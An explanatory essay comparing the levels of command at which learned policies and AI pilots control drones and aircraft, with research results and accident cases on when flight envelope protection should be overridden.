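In a ten-second turn, a policy that picks a new heading every 0.4 seconds makes 25 decisions. A policy that sets the control surfaces 50 times a second makes 500, and one that sets motor speeds 500 times a second makes 5,000. If the turn goes badly, the decisions that caused it are much harder to identify when there are thousands of them.

Training also gives less weight to later rewards. A reward *k* steps ahead counts for γ^*k* of its value, where γ is slightly below 1, so the policy's effective planning horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps, or 40 seconds at one decision every 0.4 seconds but only 2 seconds at 50 decisions a second. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a small winged drone at 50 decisions a second and raised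 γ to 0.999, extending this horizon to 20 seconds.

Early in training, a policy's commands are close to random. Random heading changes produce a strange route, but the aircraft keeps flying because conventional software holds it steady. Random control-surface angles can stall or tumble it within seconds, before the policy can receive any reward for the task itself. Van Hamersveld and colleagues ran into this problem. At first they ended each simulated flight when the angle of attack passed 25°, but many flights ended that way without the policy learning to avoid the stall. They then succeeded by adding a penalty that grew as the angle rose past a warning value. They also split the training into ten stages, the first mainly for learning to fly at all.

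Detailed commands also make the policy depend more on an accurate model of the aircraft. If a policy commands a roll rate, an inner controller measures the actual rate and corrects the difference, so a small error in the simulated weight or drag has little effect. A policy that sets the motors or control surfaces directly has to make those corrections itself.

Delay matters more at lower levels of command because the corrections there are faster. A delay of τ seconds shifts a correction that repeats *f* times a second by 360*f*τ degrees. With a delay of 60 milliseconds, a heading correction at 0.2 cycles a second arrives about 4° late, which is harmless, but an attitude correction at 3 cycles a second arrives about 65° late. The actuators and the airframe add further lag, and if the total reaches 180°, the correction pushes the aircraft further in the direction it is already swinging.

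Developers can reduce this problem by including the delay in training. *Learning End-to-End Control for Omnidirectional Aerial Motion on Overactuated Tilt-rotor Quadrotors* (2026) measured the delays on a real drone and simulated them in both the sensors and the actuators, because delays left out of training could cause growing oscillations. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), which studied a drone that changes shape to land on wheels, reports that a policy could not transfer from simulation to the real drone until training included a 20-millisecond delay and the response of the motors.

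### Comparisons on quadrotors

Quadrotors, drones with four rotors and no wings, are cheap enough for researchers to compare levels of command directly. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, trained three kinds of policy with the same observations and the same network design:

- Velocity policies requested a speed in each direction and a rate of turn, roughly like a heading, altitude and speed.
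- Body-rate policies requested a total thrust and rates of roll, pitch and yaw, which is how professional drone pilots fly and is close to an F-16's stick-level requests.
- Rotor policies set the thrust of each rotor, the nearest equivalent to setting control surfaces.

The policies followed eight test paths, from hovering to a race path flown at up to 14 metres a second. In one set of tests, the simulator matched the training exactly. The second set used a more realistic aerodynamic model and added a 20-millisecond delay. For the second set, the team trained separate policies on aircraft whose mass, drag and other properties varied at random. This technique, domain randomisation, is meant to make a policy work across a range of aircraft that includes the real one. The table gives the average distance from the path over ten policies of each kind.

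| Test | Rotor thrusts | Thrust and body rates | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover, exact model | 1.0 cm | 0.6 cm | 7.0 cm |
| Hover, changed model and delay | 11.3 cm | 0.6 cm | 6.7 cm |
| Fastest race path, exact model | 9.2 cm | 12.3 cm | 197.9 cm |
| Fastest race path, changed model and delay | Crash | 14.9 cm | 176.7 cm |

With an exact model, the rotor policies were slightly better on the fastest path. With the changed model and delay, four of the eight paths had a crash by at least one of the ten rotor policies. The body-rate policies completed all eight with modest increases in error. The velocity policies also avoided crashing, but they strayed nearly two metres from the fastest path because their commands did not reflect what the drone could do. A higher level of command was therefore not always better, and the best results came from body rates, the level that human racing pilots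 use.

The same simulations also tested conventional controllers, which calculate each command from a model of the drone instead of learning. After the change, the version that set rotor thrusts crashed on two of the eight paths, while the version that requested body rates completed them all. At least part of the weakness therefore comes from the level of command rather than from learning.

Learning was harder at the rotor level too. All the policies trained for 50 million steps. When the simulated drone's properties varied, the rotor policies learned more slowly and less consistently than on a fixed drone, and ended up performing worse. For the other two kinds of policy, variation sped up early learning.

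On a real drone, the body-rate policies exceeded 45 km/h and averaged 53 centimetres from the race path, compared with about two metres for the velocity policies. Kaufmann and colleagues did not fly the rotor policies, because communication with the drone took 60 milliseconds. They therefore did not test how direct rotor control would perform on a drone that ran the policy on board.

### Direct motor control in real flight

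Researchers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands studied that question in *End-to-end Neural Network Based Quadcopter control* (2023). According to the paper, developers of the fastest quadcopter controllers had until then avoided letting learned or other algorithms command the motors directly in real flight, to keep the controllers robust. The paper's network instead calculates the four rotor speeds directly from the drone's state.

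In the most direct real-flight comparison, *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadcopter Flight* (2023), Ferede, De Wagter and colleagues trained one policy to set rotor speeds and another to request thrust and body rates from an inner controller. Each policy flew the same small drone five times, for six laps around four gates each time.

| Time for six laps | Rotor speeds | Thrust and body rates | Lead of rotor-speed policy |
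|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 15.75 s | 17.14 s | 1.39 s |
| Real flight, average | 17.35 s | 17.40 s | 0.05 s |
| Real flight, fastest | 17.09 s | 17.26 s | 0.17 s |

The rotor-speed policy lost almost all of its advantage in real flight. It took about 10% longer than in simulation, while the body-rate policy took only 1.5% longer. The rotor-speed policy's remaining average lead of 0.05 seconds is small compared with the variation between its own flights, whose times differed by up to 0.43 seconds. The lead came mainly from the first lap, which began from a hover, so rapid acceleration helped.

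The rotor-speed policy also needed much more modelling to get this far. Its simulator modelled the forces from each rotor and used two small neural networks to correct errors in them. In flight, the drone also measured unexpected forces and fed them back to the policy. A simple drag model and a 0.03-second lag in the inner controller's response were enough for the body-rate policy.

The two policies also differed in more than their level of command, because the body-rate policy had limits that the rotor-speed policy didn't. Ferede and colleagues capped the body rates it could command at about 172° a second on each axis, and also capped its thrust, to leave the inner controller some spare motor power for correcting disturbances. The absence of these caps may explain part of the rotor-speed policy's advantage in simulation.

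By 2025, direct motor control was good enough to win races. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the TU Delft drone that won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, beating three human world champions in turn. Its policy, a network with three layers of 64 neurons, ran on the drone's flight controller and set the motors 500 times a second, with no inner controller between them. The drone reached about 100 km/h. Its best recorded time in its heats against them was 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds.

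During training, the team varied most of the drone's simulated properties by 40 to 50%, though less for the fastest policy. On that policy's best lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes fell outside a 30% band around the model's values, but the drone stayed under control. Simulation predicted lap times well but crashes less well, because it did not reproduce errors in the drone's position estimate. The team's most reliable policy succeeded in 88.4% of its 43 flights, and most failures were related to hardware or development. A faster policy completed five of its seven flights and crashed twice, when hard manoeuvres exceeded the accelerometer's range and corrupted the position estimate.

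The victory shows that direct motor control can work at the highest level of the sport, but not that such low-level control was necessary. Bahnam and colleagues note that an earlier drone, Swift, beat champions in 2022 with thrust and body-rate commands. Swift flew a different track with different sensors, so the higher top speed in Abu Dhabi cannot be credited to the motor commands alone. *SkyDreamer* (2025) extended direct control on the same model of racing drone, with a policy that converts processed camera images into motor commands without a separate estimate of the drone's position.

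### Winged aircraft in simulation

For winged aircraft, researchers often avoid the problem by keeping the AI's commands broad. Sun and Tan (2026), in *BVR Sim*, built an open simulator for training AI in air combat beyond visual range. By default, a policy chooses every 0.4 seconds from:

- 15 changes of heading, up to 45° either way
- 15 changes of altitude, up to 80 metres up or down
- 9 changes of speed, up to 80 metres a second faster or slower
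- whether to fire

This gives 4,050 possible combinations. A conventional controller for each aircraft type turns the chosen combination into surface and throttle commands. The simulator calculates the motion in steps of at most 0.02 seconds, or at least 20 steps per decision. Sun and Tan chose this arrangement so that a policy could practise tactics without first learning to keep the aircraft stable.

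Broad commands also keep the same meaning on different aircraft. A policy trained only on the F-16 flew four other types without retraining and won an average of 45.5% of its fights, once each aircraft had a suitable controller. A policy that had learned the F-16's tail angles would have had to relearn them for an aircraft with a different tail. Sun and Tan did not train such a policy for comparison, so their result supports the convenience of broad commands but does not measure the performance lost by using them.

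A flight controller can also take away some freedom of manoeuvre. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) describes a flight controller as necessary to make the combat decisions manageable, but notes that existing controllers kept the tactical policy from commanding the aircraft's attitude directly. The paper instead trains two networks separately for a simulated uncrewed aircraft. One chooses a pitch and roll angle, and the other works out the control surface angles that achieve them.

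An AI can learn aerobatics in simulation using stick-level commands. Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to fly loops, barrel rolls and Immelmann turns (a half loop followed by a half roll) in simulations of the F-16 and the Hürjet, a Turkish jet trainer. The policies sent stick, rudder and throttle commands. The team rewarded them for matching the roll, flight path, heading and speed of a test pilot's manoeuvre, or of an idealised version of it, at each moment. It also penalised large changes between consecutive commands, because these made the aircraft oscillate. Longer manoeuvres took more training and allowed more errors to build up. The policies are intended for a training simulator and have not flown a real aircraft.

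The agents in DARPA's dogfighting programme had similar controls. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Search (2025), a US Air Force test pilot, states that they commanded the stick, rudder and throttle. This supports the view that the X-62A's agents sent stick-level requests. Search adds that an agent is unlikely to succeed if it controls the aircraft's surfaces directly, but cites earlier work for this claim and does not test it.

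*Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets* (Gaudet, 2026) found an advantage for lower-level control in simulations of an uncrewed interceptor. One policy commanded how fast the control surfaces should move, while another only adjusted the settings of a conventional autopilot. The two policies performed about equally in ideal conditions. When the aerodynamics were uncertain or the target manoeuvred, the policy that commanded the surfaces did better than the other, and the unaided autopilot did worst. Gaudet gave the policy a form of memory, which helped it cope with a wide range of flight conditions.

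### Direct surface control on a real winged drone

Van Hamersveld and colleagues then flew their policy on a real aircraft, a 2.9-kilogram drone with a 1.7-metre wingspan. The policy set the throttle, ailerons, elevator and rudder and bypassed the autopilot completely. Its task was to use one camera to steer towards another aircraft.

The team estimated the drone's aerodynamics from three test flights. Because these estimates were rough, the team gradually increased the random variation in the aircraft's properties to 30% during training. They trained more than 120 policies before one succeeded in flight.

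For the first real tests, software drew an imaginary target into the camera's data, so the team could test the policy's flying separately from the camera's ability to find a target. The drone passed through a stationary imaginary target in five of six attempts. With a moving one, it came within three metres in four of eight attempts and had two near misses. The team aborted the other two because the drone was steering away. With a real target aircraft, the team counted three successes in six attempts. Most of the failures probably came from the camera or a poor estimate of the target's position, so these figures understate how well the policy could control the aircraft.

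Timing also made a large difference here. In early flights, the policy received data about the aircraft 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second. The team saw matching the two rates as one of the keys to success.

Some flaws also carried over from the simulator. The policy swung the rudder rapidly back and forth both in simulation and in flight, where the drone visibly yawed from side to side. Earlier policies, with a weaker penalty for high angles of attack, had done this with the elevator and repeatedly driven it to its limits. The policy avoided stalls only because it had learned to. It kept the drone at moderate angles of attack in the conditions it had trained for, but no lower-level system would have blocked a command that led to a stall.

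This arrangement also let a navigation error cause a loss of control. In simulations that began far from the target, the estimated distance sometimes far exceeded any in the training data. The policy then behaved erratically, and some flights ended in a loss of control. The team also tested conventional guidance methods, which commanded an acceleration and left the control surfaces to an autopilot. With those methods, the main problem at greater distances was losing sight of the target.

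### Why language models need the higher levels

A small network can choose a command in a couple of milliseconds. Large language models, which have billions of parameters, take far longer. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) connected language models to drones. One turn, in which a model reads the latest information and issues a command, typically took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, but there was no upper limit.

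The number of control steps that pass during a turn is the delay multiplied by the loop rate:

- At 50 steps a second, 0.6 to 3.1 seconds is 30 to 155 steps.
- At 500 steps a second, it is 300 to 1,550 steps.

A fighter flying at 400 knots covers about 120 to 640 metres in that time, and in a 5 g turn its heading changes by 8° to 40°. This delay could be acceptable if the model's command is "turn east", because the autopilot keeps flying the aircraft in the meantime. The delay would be far too long for stabilising an aircraft like the F-16. If a small disturbance doubled every half second, it would be more than 70 times larger after 3.1 seconds.

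Ramos Silva and Burke therefore left stabilisation to the autopilot, which runs hundreds of times a second, and had the models issue commands such as taking off or flying to a point. The models were still poor at timing. When asked to hold a position for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials, so ordinary software has to handle anything with a deadline.

Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots*, measured the effect of delay on a simulated drone. A conventional program controlled the drone 30 to 50 times a second, while a model that interprets images gave occasional advice. The drone flew at 0.5 metres a second while it waited for an answer and could recover from an error of about 2.5 metres, so the answer had to arrive within about five seconds.

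The team ran the same models on a desktop and on a laptop. The largest model answered in 3.3 seconds on the desktop and completed every mission. On the laptop, it took 31 seconds and completed 31% of them. A medium-sized model slowed from 3.3 seconds on the desktop to 11.5 on the laptop, and its success rate fell from 100% to 40%. Their answers were in the correct format about as often on both machines, so the delay is the likely cause of the failures. The smallest model answered in 2.4 seconds on the laptop and completed 80% of its missions.

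Faster models may be able to give lower-level commands. *AutoFly* (2026) describes a model that turns images and spoken instructions into flight commands. It processes one image while its language component works on the previous one, which cut the delay from 120 to 85 milliseconds and raised the rate to 15 commands a second. That is near the bottom of the range for stick-level requests and far below the rate of a motor or control-surface loop. *AeroDASH* (2026) addresses a related problem. The drone keeps moving while the model works, so each command is based on an old image. The flight controller needs a smooth path to follow between commands, because abrupt changes could destabilise the drone.

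### Do results from small drones apply to crewed aircraft?

The results from drones may largely apply to other aircraft, because their causes (long decision sequences, modelling errors and delays) affect any vehicle. Kaufmann and colleagues point to earlier work on simulated walking in which policies also did better with a low-level controller beneath them. Training methods have also carried over between types of aircraft. Van Hamersveld and colleagues adapted a training program for quadcopters to their winged drone.

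A given delay does less harm in a larger aircraft of the same shape, because response times grow roughly with the square root of size. An F-16 has about six times the wingspan of the Delft drone, so a version of the drone scaled up to that wingspan would respond about 2.4 times more slowly.

Search, by contrast, argues that conclusions from drone simulations would probably be invalid for high-performance aircraft, because these aircraft differ from drones in speed and manoeuvrability, even if the observations, commands and rewards were the same.

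The aerodynamics support this view. The force from a control surface grows with the square of airspeed, so the same tail angle produces nine times as much force at 450 knots as at 150. On the fighter that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the roll control reversed at high angles of attack. Varying a simulated property by 30 or 50% around its normal value would never produce a reversal, and simulators are least accurate near the stall. The Delft drone is also naturally stable in pitch, according to the team's measurements, whereas the F-16 is not. The drone's success therefore doesn't refute the doubts raised in Search about controlling a fighter's surfaces directly.

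Drone teams can also accept crashes and learn from them. A success rate of 88% was good enough to develop a racing drone, but one failure in eight flights would be unacceptable in a crewed aircraft.

The difficulties of low-level control are more likely to carry over to full-size aircraft than its benefits. The racing drones gained speed by using the full power of their motors. An F-16 flying fast at its 9 g limit has no such reserve, because a policy that commanded the tail directly could turn more tightly only by exceeding that limit. Direct control might help more at low speed, where the angle-of-attack limiter stops the wing from producing all the lift it could. No publicly known test has measured that gain by flying the same full-size aircraft with an AI at both levels of command.

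## When can only a bypass of the protection save the aircraft?

The clearest case is the F-16's deep stall, which the pilot escapes by switching off the protection and moving the tail directly. In other emergencies, the protection has acted on false data or withheld performance the pilot wanted. It might also no longer suit an aircraft that has been damaged. These cases are weaker arguments for connecting an AI permanently to the control surfaces, because a guarded override would usually be enough. This is a switch or command, normally off, that suspends the protection for a particular purpose. Either kind of access helps only if the AI recognises the emergency.

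### Rocking an F-16 out of a deep stall

At very high angles of attack, air striking the front of the F-16's fuselage and the thin extensions ahead of its wings pushes the nose up. The tail has lost much of its effect and can barely push the nose back down. On the similar fighter that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the upward and downward pushes balanced near a 60° angle of attack with the tail fully nose-down. The balance is stable, so the air pushes the nose back if it rises or drops a little. The aircraft falls almost flat, with little forward speed. In *Simulator study of stall/post-stall characteristics of a fighter airplane*, pilots could fly the simulated F-16 into this kind of balance and had difficulty getting out.

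At an angle of attack of 30°, full nose-down tail still lowers the nose, but just below 60° the total moment is nose-up even with the tail in that position. The moment must change direction somewhere in between. Full nose-down tail completes the recovery once the angle of attack is below that point, but above it the nose drifts back to 60°.

The normal control law is designed to keep the angle of attack below about 25°. At 60°, it therefore moves the tail fully nose-down and keeps it there, whatever the pilot does with the stick. This would be the right command at 30°, but in a deep stall it holds the aircraft at its balance point. The tail can't move any further nose-down, so the only way to lower the nose further is to swing it up and down.

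The manual pitch override switch makes this possible by giving the pilot control of the tail again. The most specific public description of how it does so is a second-hand account in a flight-simulator forum thread, *flcs caused backflips during pitch down motions*. A contributor there relays an F-16 maintainer's explanation that the switch removes the angle-of-attack feedback that otherwise keeps the tail at full deflection.

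A simplified example shows why rocking works. On Nguyen and colleagues' fighter, moving the tail fully nose-up shifted the balance point from 60° to 66°. If nothing damped the motion, the nose would swing as far past each balance point as it started from it:

1. The nose is at rest at 60°. The pilot holds the switch and pulls, which moves the balance point to 66°. The nose rises past it to 72°.
2. As the nose starts to fall, the pilot pushes. The balance point returns to 60°, now 12° below the nose, and the nose swings down to 48°.
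3. If 48° is below the angle where the moment changes direction, the nose keeps falling and the aircraft picks up speed.
4. If not, the pilot pulls again as the nose rises. It goes up to 84°, and the next push brings it down to 36°.

In a real aircraft, damping reduces each swing, and the pitching moments change less evenly than in an idealized model. Timing matters more than force, because pushing the nose down while it is still rising takes energy out of the swing.

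The emergency procedure described in Twin & Turbine has four steps: release the controls, hold the override switch, move the stick in time with the nose, and eject if the aircraft is still out of control at the minimum altitude. The pilot who wrote the account started the manoeuvre at 15,000 feet and was out of control at 13,000. The minimum altitude for ejection was 10,000 feet, so the pilot had 3,000 feet in which to regain control.

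The aircraft can also get stuck upside down at a large negative angle of attack. For that case, Code One (1986), a magazine for F-16 crews, advises the pilot to hold the switch and push the stick fully forward, then pull when the nose moves towards the sky, or after a count of three if nothing happens.

Rocking does not end every departure. FlightGlobal reports that the F-16 entered violent spins in tests with pods beside the engine inlet and heavy loads under one wing. The deep-stall procedure was inadequate, and the team twice had to deploy a spin-recovery parachute. It then developed another procedure, in which the pilot holds the same switch but leaves the stick in the middle. Evangelou, Self and colleagues assessed the deep-stall recovery in 2001 and proposed an augmented method that they considered more reliable.

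An AI that has only the stick and throttle cannot rock an F-16 out of a deep stall, because the control law would hold the tail fully nose-down however well the AI timed its inputs. The AI would have less control over the aircraft than a human pilot, who can reach the override switch. On a crewed test aircraft the safety pilot can step in, but an uncrewed aircraft with similar aerodynamics would need its own recovery system.

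This does not require a permanent low-level path. Designers could let the AI operate the override and make it work only at angles of attack far beyond the normal limit. They could also leave the recovery to conventional software, because the rule is simple: move the tail in the direction the nose is already moving, then hold it nose-down once the nose falls far enough. Control-system changes developed in the 1979 NASA study provided a reliable recovery.

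The AI should not find it difficult to recognise a deep stall, because the angle of attack stays far above its limit, the airspeed is low, the aircraft is falling and the nose does not respond. Gyroscopes measure the pitching motion, so the AI could time its commands even if the angle-of-attack sensor had reached the end of its range. Telling a deep stall from a spin is harder, and it matters more because the two need different stick movements.

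### Protection that acts on false data

In a deep stall, the control law responds badly to sensor readings that are broadly right. The protection can also fail when the control law is sound but receives a false measurement. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. The Australian accident investigators' report, the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), describes how one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending brief false values, including very high angles of attack, and how the flight computers pushed the nose down two minutes later.

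The nose reached 8.4° below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The load factor reached −0.8 g, so anything loose accelerated towards the ceiling almost as fast as it would normally fall. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

To guard against false values, the computers compared three angle-of-attack readings and normally used the average of two of them. If one of those two suddenly differed from the other readings, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through as the remembered value expired.

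An AI with direct control of the tail might have countered the movement before the captain's stick took effect. To do so safely, it would have needed to confirm in well under two seconds that the aircraft was not close to a stall. It could have checked this by comparing the three units, but the flight computers could also make that comparison, and Airbus fixed the problem that way. According to the ATSB (2011), the redesigned software no longer lets false data from any one unit affect the result.

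Comparing sensors is less useful when most of them are wrong. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 left Bilbao for Munich with 109 people on board. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigators, found that two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze during the climb and kept reading about 4.5°.

That angle was harmless at first. But the angle at which the protection takes effect falls as an airliner approaches the speed of sound, and by Mach 0.675 it was 4.2°. The autopilot stayed engaged because it disconnects only when the measured angle is 1° above that threshold. When the co-pilot disconnected it, the protection lowered the nose. Normally this would have reduced the measured angle and stopped the protection, but the frozen sensors kept reporting 4.5°, and the threshold fell further as the aircraft gained speed in the descent.

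The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. The captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off about 4,000 feet below the original altitude, then had to keep pulling to stay level. During the descent, the computers had rejected the one working sensor because its readings differed from those of the two frozen ones.

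The crew found no procedure for the situation and exchanged messages with technicians on the ground. At the technicians' first suggestion, they switched off the air data unit connected to the working sensor, saw no change and switched it back on. At 08:59, 55 minutes after the dive began, the crew switched off one of the other two units. The computers no longer had enough valid data for normal law, so they changed to alternate law and turned off the protection. The crew could then release the stick, and the autopilot worked again.

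An AI with ordinary navigation data could have found the fault much sooner. In still air with the wings close to level, the angle of attack is roughly the pitch angle minus the flight path angle. When the captain took over, the nose was 3.5° below the horizon. The aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet a minute at around 415 knots, so its flight path was about 5.4° below the horizon. The true angle of attack was therefore about −3.5° + 5.4° = 1.9°, less than half of what the frozen sensors reported. The reading had also stayed constant while the nose dropped by 8°, which is hard to explain if the sensors were working.

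Once the AI had found the fault, it would have needed only the switches for the air data units, not direct control of the surfaces. A month after the flight, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened again, and warned that in some conditions even full back stick might not stop the nose going down. EASA (2012), Europe's aviation regulator, had already given crews of the same aircraft family an emergency procedure to keep one unit on and turn two off if the displayed protection speed jumped suddenly during a manoeuvre. An AI connected only at the stick could not turn the units off.

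An override may still come too late. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS adjusted the tail to lower the nose at high angles of attack, using data from one sensor at a time. False readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Pilots could disable the software by switching off the electric motor that trims the tail. The crew in the second accident did this, but the tail was already trimmed far nose-down and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. An AI would need an override that works quickly and leaves it a way to undo what the protection has already done.

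The same kind of sensor fault can also keep protection from acting. Flight Safety Foundation describes an Airbus A320 on a check flight near Perpignan in 2008. Water had entered two angle-of-attack sensors during rinsing three days earlier and froze during cruise. The crew later slowed down to check the low-speed protection, unaware that the sensors were stuck at an angle too low to trigger it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all seven people on board. An AI that has learned only that false data triggers unnecessary protection could wrongly rely on the protection to act in a case like this.

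### Protection that withholds performance

On US Airways flight 1549, the flight envelope protection worked as designed but gave the pilot less lift than the wing could deliver. On 15 January 2009, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust. The captain landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

Just before touchdown, the captain raised the nose to slow the descent, in a manoeuvre called the flare. He held the stick fully back for the last 50 feet. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the aircraft hit the water at an angle of attack of 13° to 14°, while the maximum allowed for its weight and flap setting was 17.5°. The protection had weakened the aircraft's response to the stick even though the angle was still about 3.5° below the maximum. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the regulator's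 account, states that the protection "inhibited the flare".

The likely reason was a term in the control law that damps the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft climbs and slows down, then descends and speeds up. A technical study quoted in *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a thread on a pilots' forum, found that this term reduced the nose's response as the captain pulled further back. The study calculated a descent rate of 750 feet a minute at touchdown.

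The extra angle of attack that the protection withheld might have mattered. If it had produced 15% more lift, the aircraft would have gained an upward acceleration of about 5 feet per second squared. Over two seconds, that would have cut the descent rate from 12.5 to about 3 feet per second. The real gain would have been smaller, because extra lift also brings extra drag. Timing would also have been critical, because if the captain had used the extra lift a few seconds early, the aircraft could have levelled off above the water and then dropped with too little speed left for another flare.

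The NTSB noted that the protection let the captain pull fully back without risk of a stall. It recommended that airlines teach pilots about the weakened response, but did not conclude that the captain should have been able to bypass the protection. It also credited the captain with starting the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. Without that unit running, the aircraft would have left normal law and lost its stall protection.

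The difficulty began earlier, with the aircraft 15 to 19 knots below the lowest recommended speed in the last 200 feet. Ground-proximity alerts probably blocked the low-speed warning, and the captain was under great stress. The NTSB noted that at the recommended speed, the angle of attack would not have reached the protection threshold. An AI could have helped most by holding that speed with ordinary stick commands. A guarded override could in principle have released the last 3.5°, but the AI would have had only about four seconds from 50 feet to decide to use it and flare.

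Supporters of softer limits more often cite China Airlines flight 006, whose crew pulled about twice the aircraft's design load factor and survived. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the aircraft was flying at 41,000 feet with 274 people on board on 19 February 1985 when one of its right engines lost thrust. The uneven thrust pulled the nose to the right. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it kept turning the control wheel left until it reached its limit. The aircraft slowed from about 251 to 221 knots in just over two minutes and began to roll right.

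The captain disconnected the autopilot without applying any rudder. The aircraft rolled over, pitched to nearly 70° nose-down and dived into cloud. The load factor reached 4.8 g at about 30,500 feet and 5.1 g at about 19,000 feet, and the air tore off large parts of the tail. The captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and the horizon was visible. Two people were seriously injured.

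Critics of hard limits argue that a 2.5 g limit would have prevented those pulls and probably doomed the aircraft. How much height a harder pull saves can be estimated. At a constant speed and load factor, an aircraft pulling out of a dive at angle θ loses

Δ*h* = (*V*²/*g*) ln[(*n* − cos θ)/(*n* − 1)]

where *V* is its speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *n* is the load factor. From a 60° dive at 500 knots, it loses about 6,400 feet at 2.5 g and 2,600 feet at 5 g. The crew pulled hard twice and levelled off at 9,500 feet. A difference of 3,800 feet each time would have used up most of that height. But 4.8 and 5.1 g were momentary peaks, so the real difference was probably much smaller.

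The final recovery did not need an excessive load factor. The NTSB gives the stalling speed as about 155 knots, and the aircraft was flying at about 180 knots when the captain saw the horizon, so its wing could produce at most (180/155)², or about 1.35 g. The two hard pulls had slowed the descent, but the crew regained control because they could see which way up they were.

Airbus replied that an A320 would never have entered the dive, because its protections would have kept it level despite the failed engine. This is plausible as long as the protections are working. But in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, an A330, and the flight computers switched to alternate law, which has no stall protection. The crew stalled the aircraft, and 228 people died.

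An AI would probably have avoided the China Airlines dive with ordinary controls. It could have applied rudder when the engine failed, or descended before the aircraft became so slow. In the cloud, the crew thought their attitude displays had failed, but an AI reading the same instruments would not have needed to see the horizon. If it had still ended up in the dive, overriding the load limit might have reduced the height lost, but would also have risked breaking the aircraft. The 5.1 g reached in the dive was well past the roughly 3.8 g that an airliner's structure should withstand.

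### Flying a damaged aircraft

A control law calculates surface movements for an intact aircraft, but its feedback can compensate for a good deal of damage, so damage doesn't always justify letting an AI take over below it. Suppose a control law multiplies the difference between the requested and actual pitch rate by a number large enough to achieve 10/11, or 91%, of the request. If the tail loses half its effect, the same law still achieves 5/6, or 83%. The 747 of flight 006 had lost large parts of its tail, including most of both outer elevators, and its ordinary autopilot still flew it down to 2,500 feet on the approach to San Francisco.

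Feedback is no longer enough when the remaining control surfaces reach the limits of their travel. This happens sooner on an aircraft like the F-16, whose tail has to stabilise it as well as steer it. A control law can also make the situation worse when damage couples movements that are normally separate, so that a command to pitch up also rolls the aircraft.

Adaptive controllers, which change their own settings when the aircraft does not respond as expected, can compensate for some of this. In the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 whose control law included neural networks that adapted during flight. When software imitated a jammed tail surface in one test, the networks generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft also became prone to rolling oscillations as the pilot's corrections fell out of step with the aircraft's response. In a DARPA-funded test in 2008, a Rockwell Collins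 controller flew and landed a small uncrewed model of an F/A-18 fighter after testers made it shed about 60% of one wing.

Delft University of Technology and the German Aerospace Center published results in 2024 from a test of a reinforcement learning controller on a crewed Cessna Citation business jet. The controller kept learning during the flight, which is important evidence that online learning can work on a full-size aircraft. However, the jet was structurally intact, so the test does not show that the method could save one with a missing tail surface.

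All three controllers worked in the inner loop, between the pilot's request and the control surfaces. An AI pilot could keep sending stick-level requests to such a controller, which would learn how the damaged tail responds and find new surface movements to carry out those requests.

After some failures, a pilot can control the aircraft with engine thrust alone. In 1989 United Airlines flight 232 lost all hydraulic power, so the crew could not move any control surface. They steered with the engines and reached a runway at Sioux City, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. In 1995 a NASA team landed an MD-11 airliner under automatic control using only engine thrust. A high-level interface already includes throttle commands, although the AI would need to control each engine separately.

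Damage also changes the flight envelope, usually by shrinking it. A cracked wing may break below its normal load limit, and a bent or iced one may stall at a lower angle of attack. The standard protection could then allow a load that breaks the wing or an angle of attack that stalls it. An AI that has identified the damage would need to tighten the limits more often than remove them, and a permanent bypass would leave it without any limits.

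### Who should be able to override a limit?

Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so a pilot who sees that a limit is wrong should be able to exceed it, especially when staying within it is certain to be fatal. The F-16 and Airbus's own procedure for frozen sensors show that even an aircraft with firm limits may need a way around them. The Airbus procedure lets the crew remove a hard limit by switching off the equipment that supports it.

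The argument for hard limits is that people under stress can make dangerous control inputs. In November 2001, the co-pilot of American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300 without full envelope protection, reacted to turbulence by pushing hard on the left and right rudder pedals alternately. The loads broke off the tail fin, and 265 people died. The co-pilot did not need to load the structure beyond its strength, and protection against those rudder reversals could have prevented the accident.

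Some of this reasoning changes when the pilot is an AI, which does not need the reassurance of a hard limit before it pulls the stick fully back. But its judgement about when to ignore a limit comes from training, and the emergencies that justify doing so are too rare to supply many examples.

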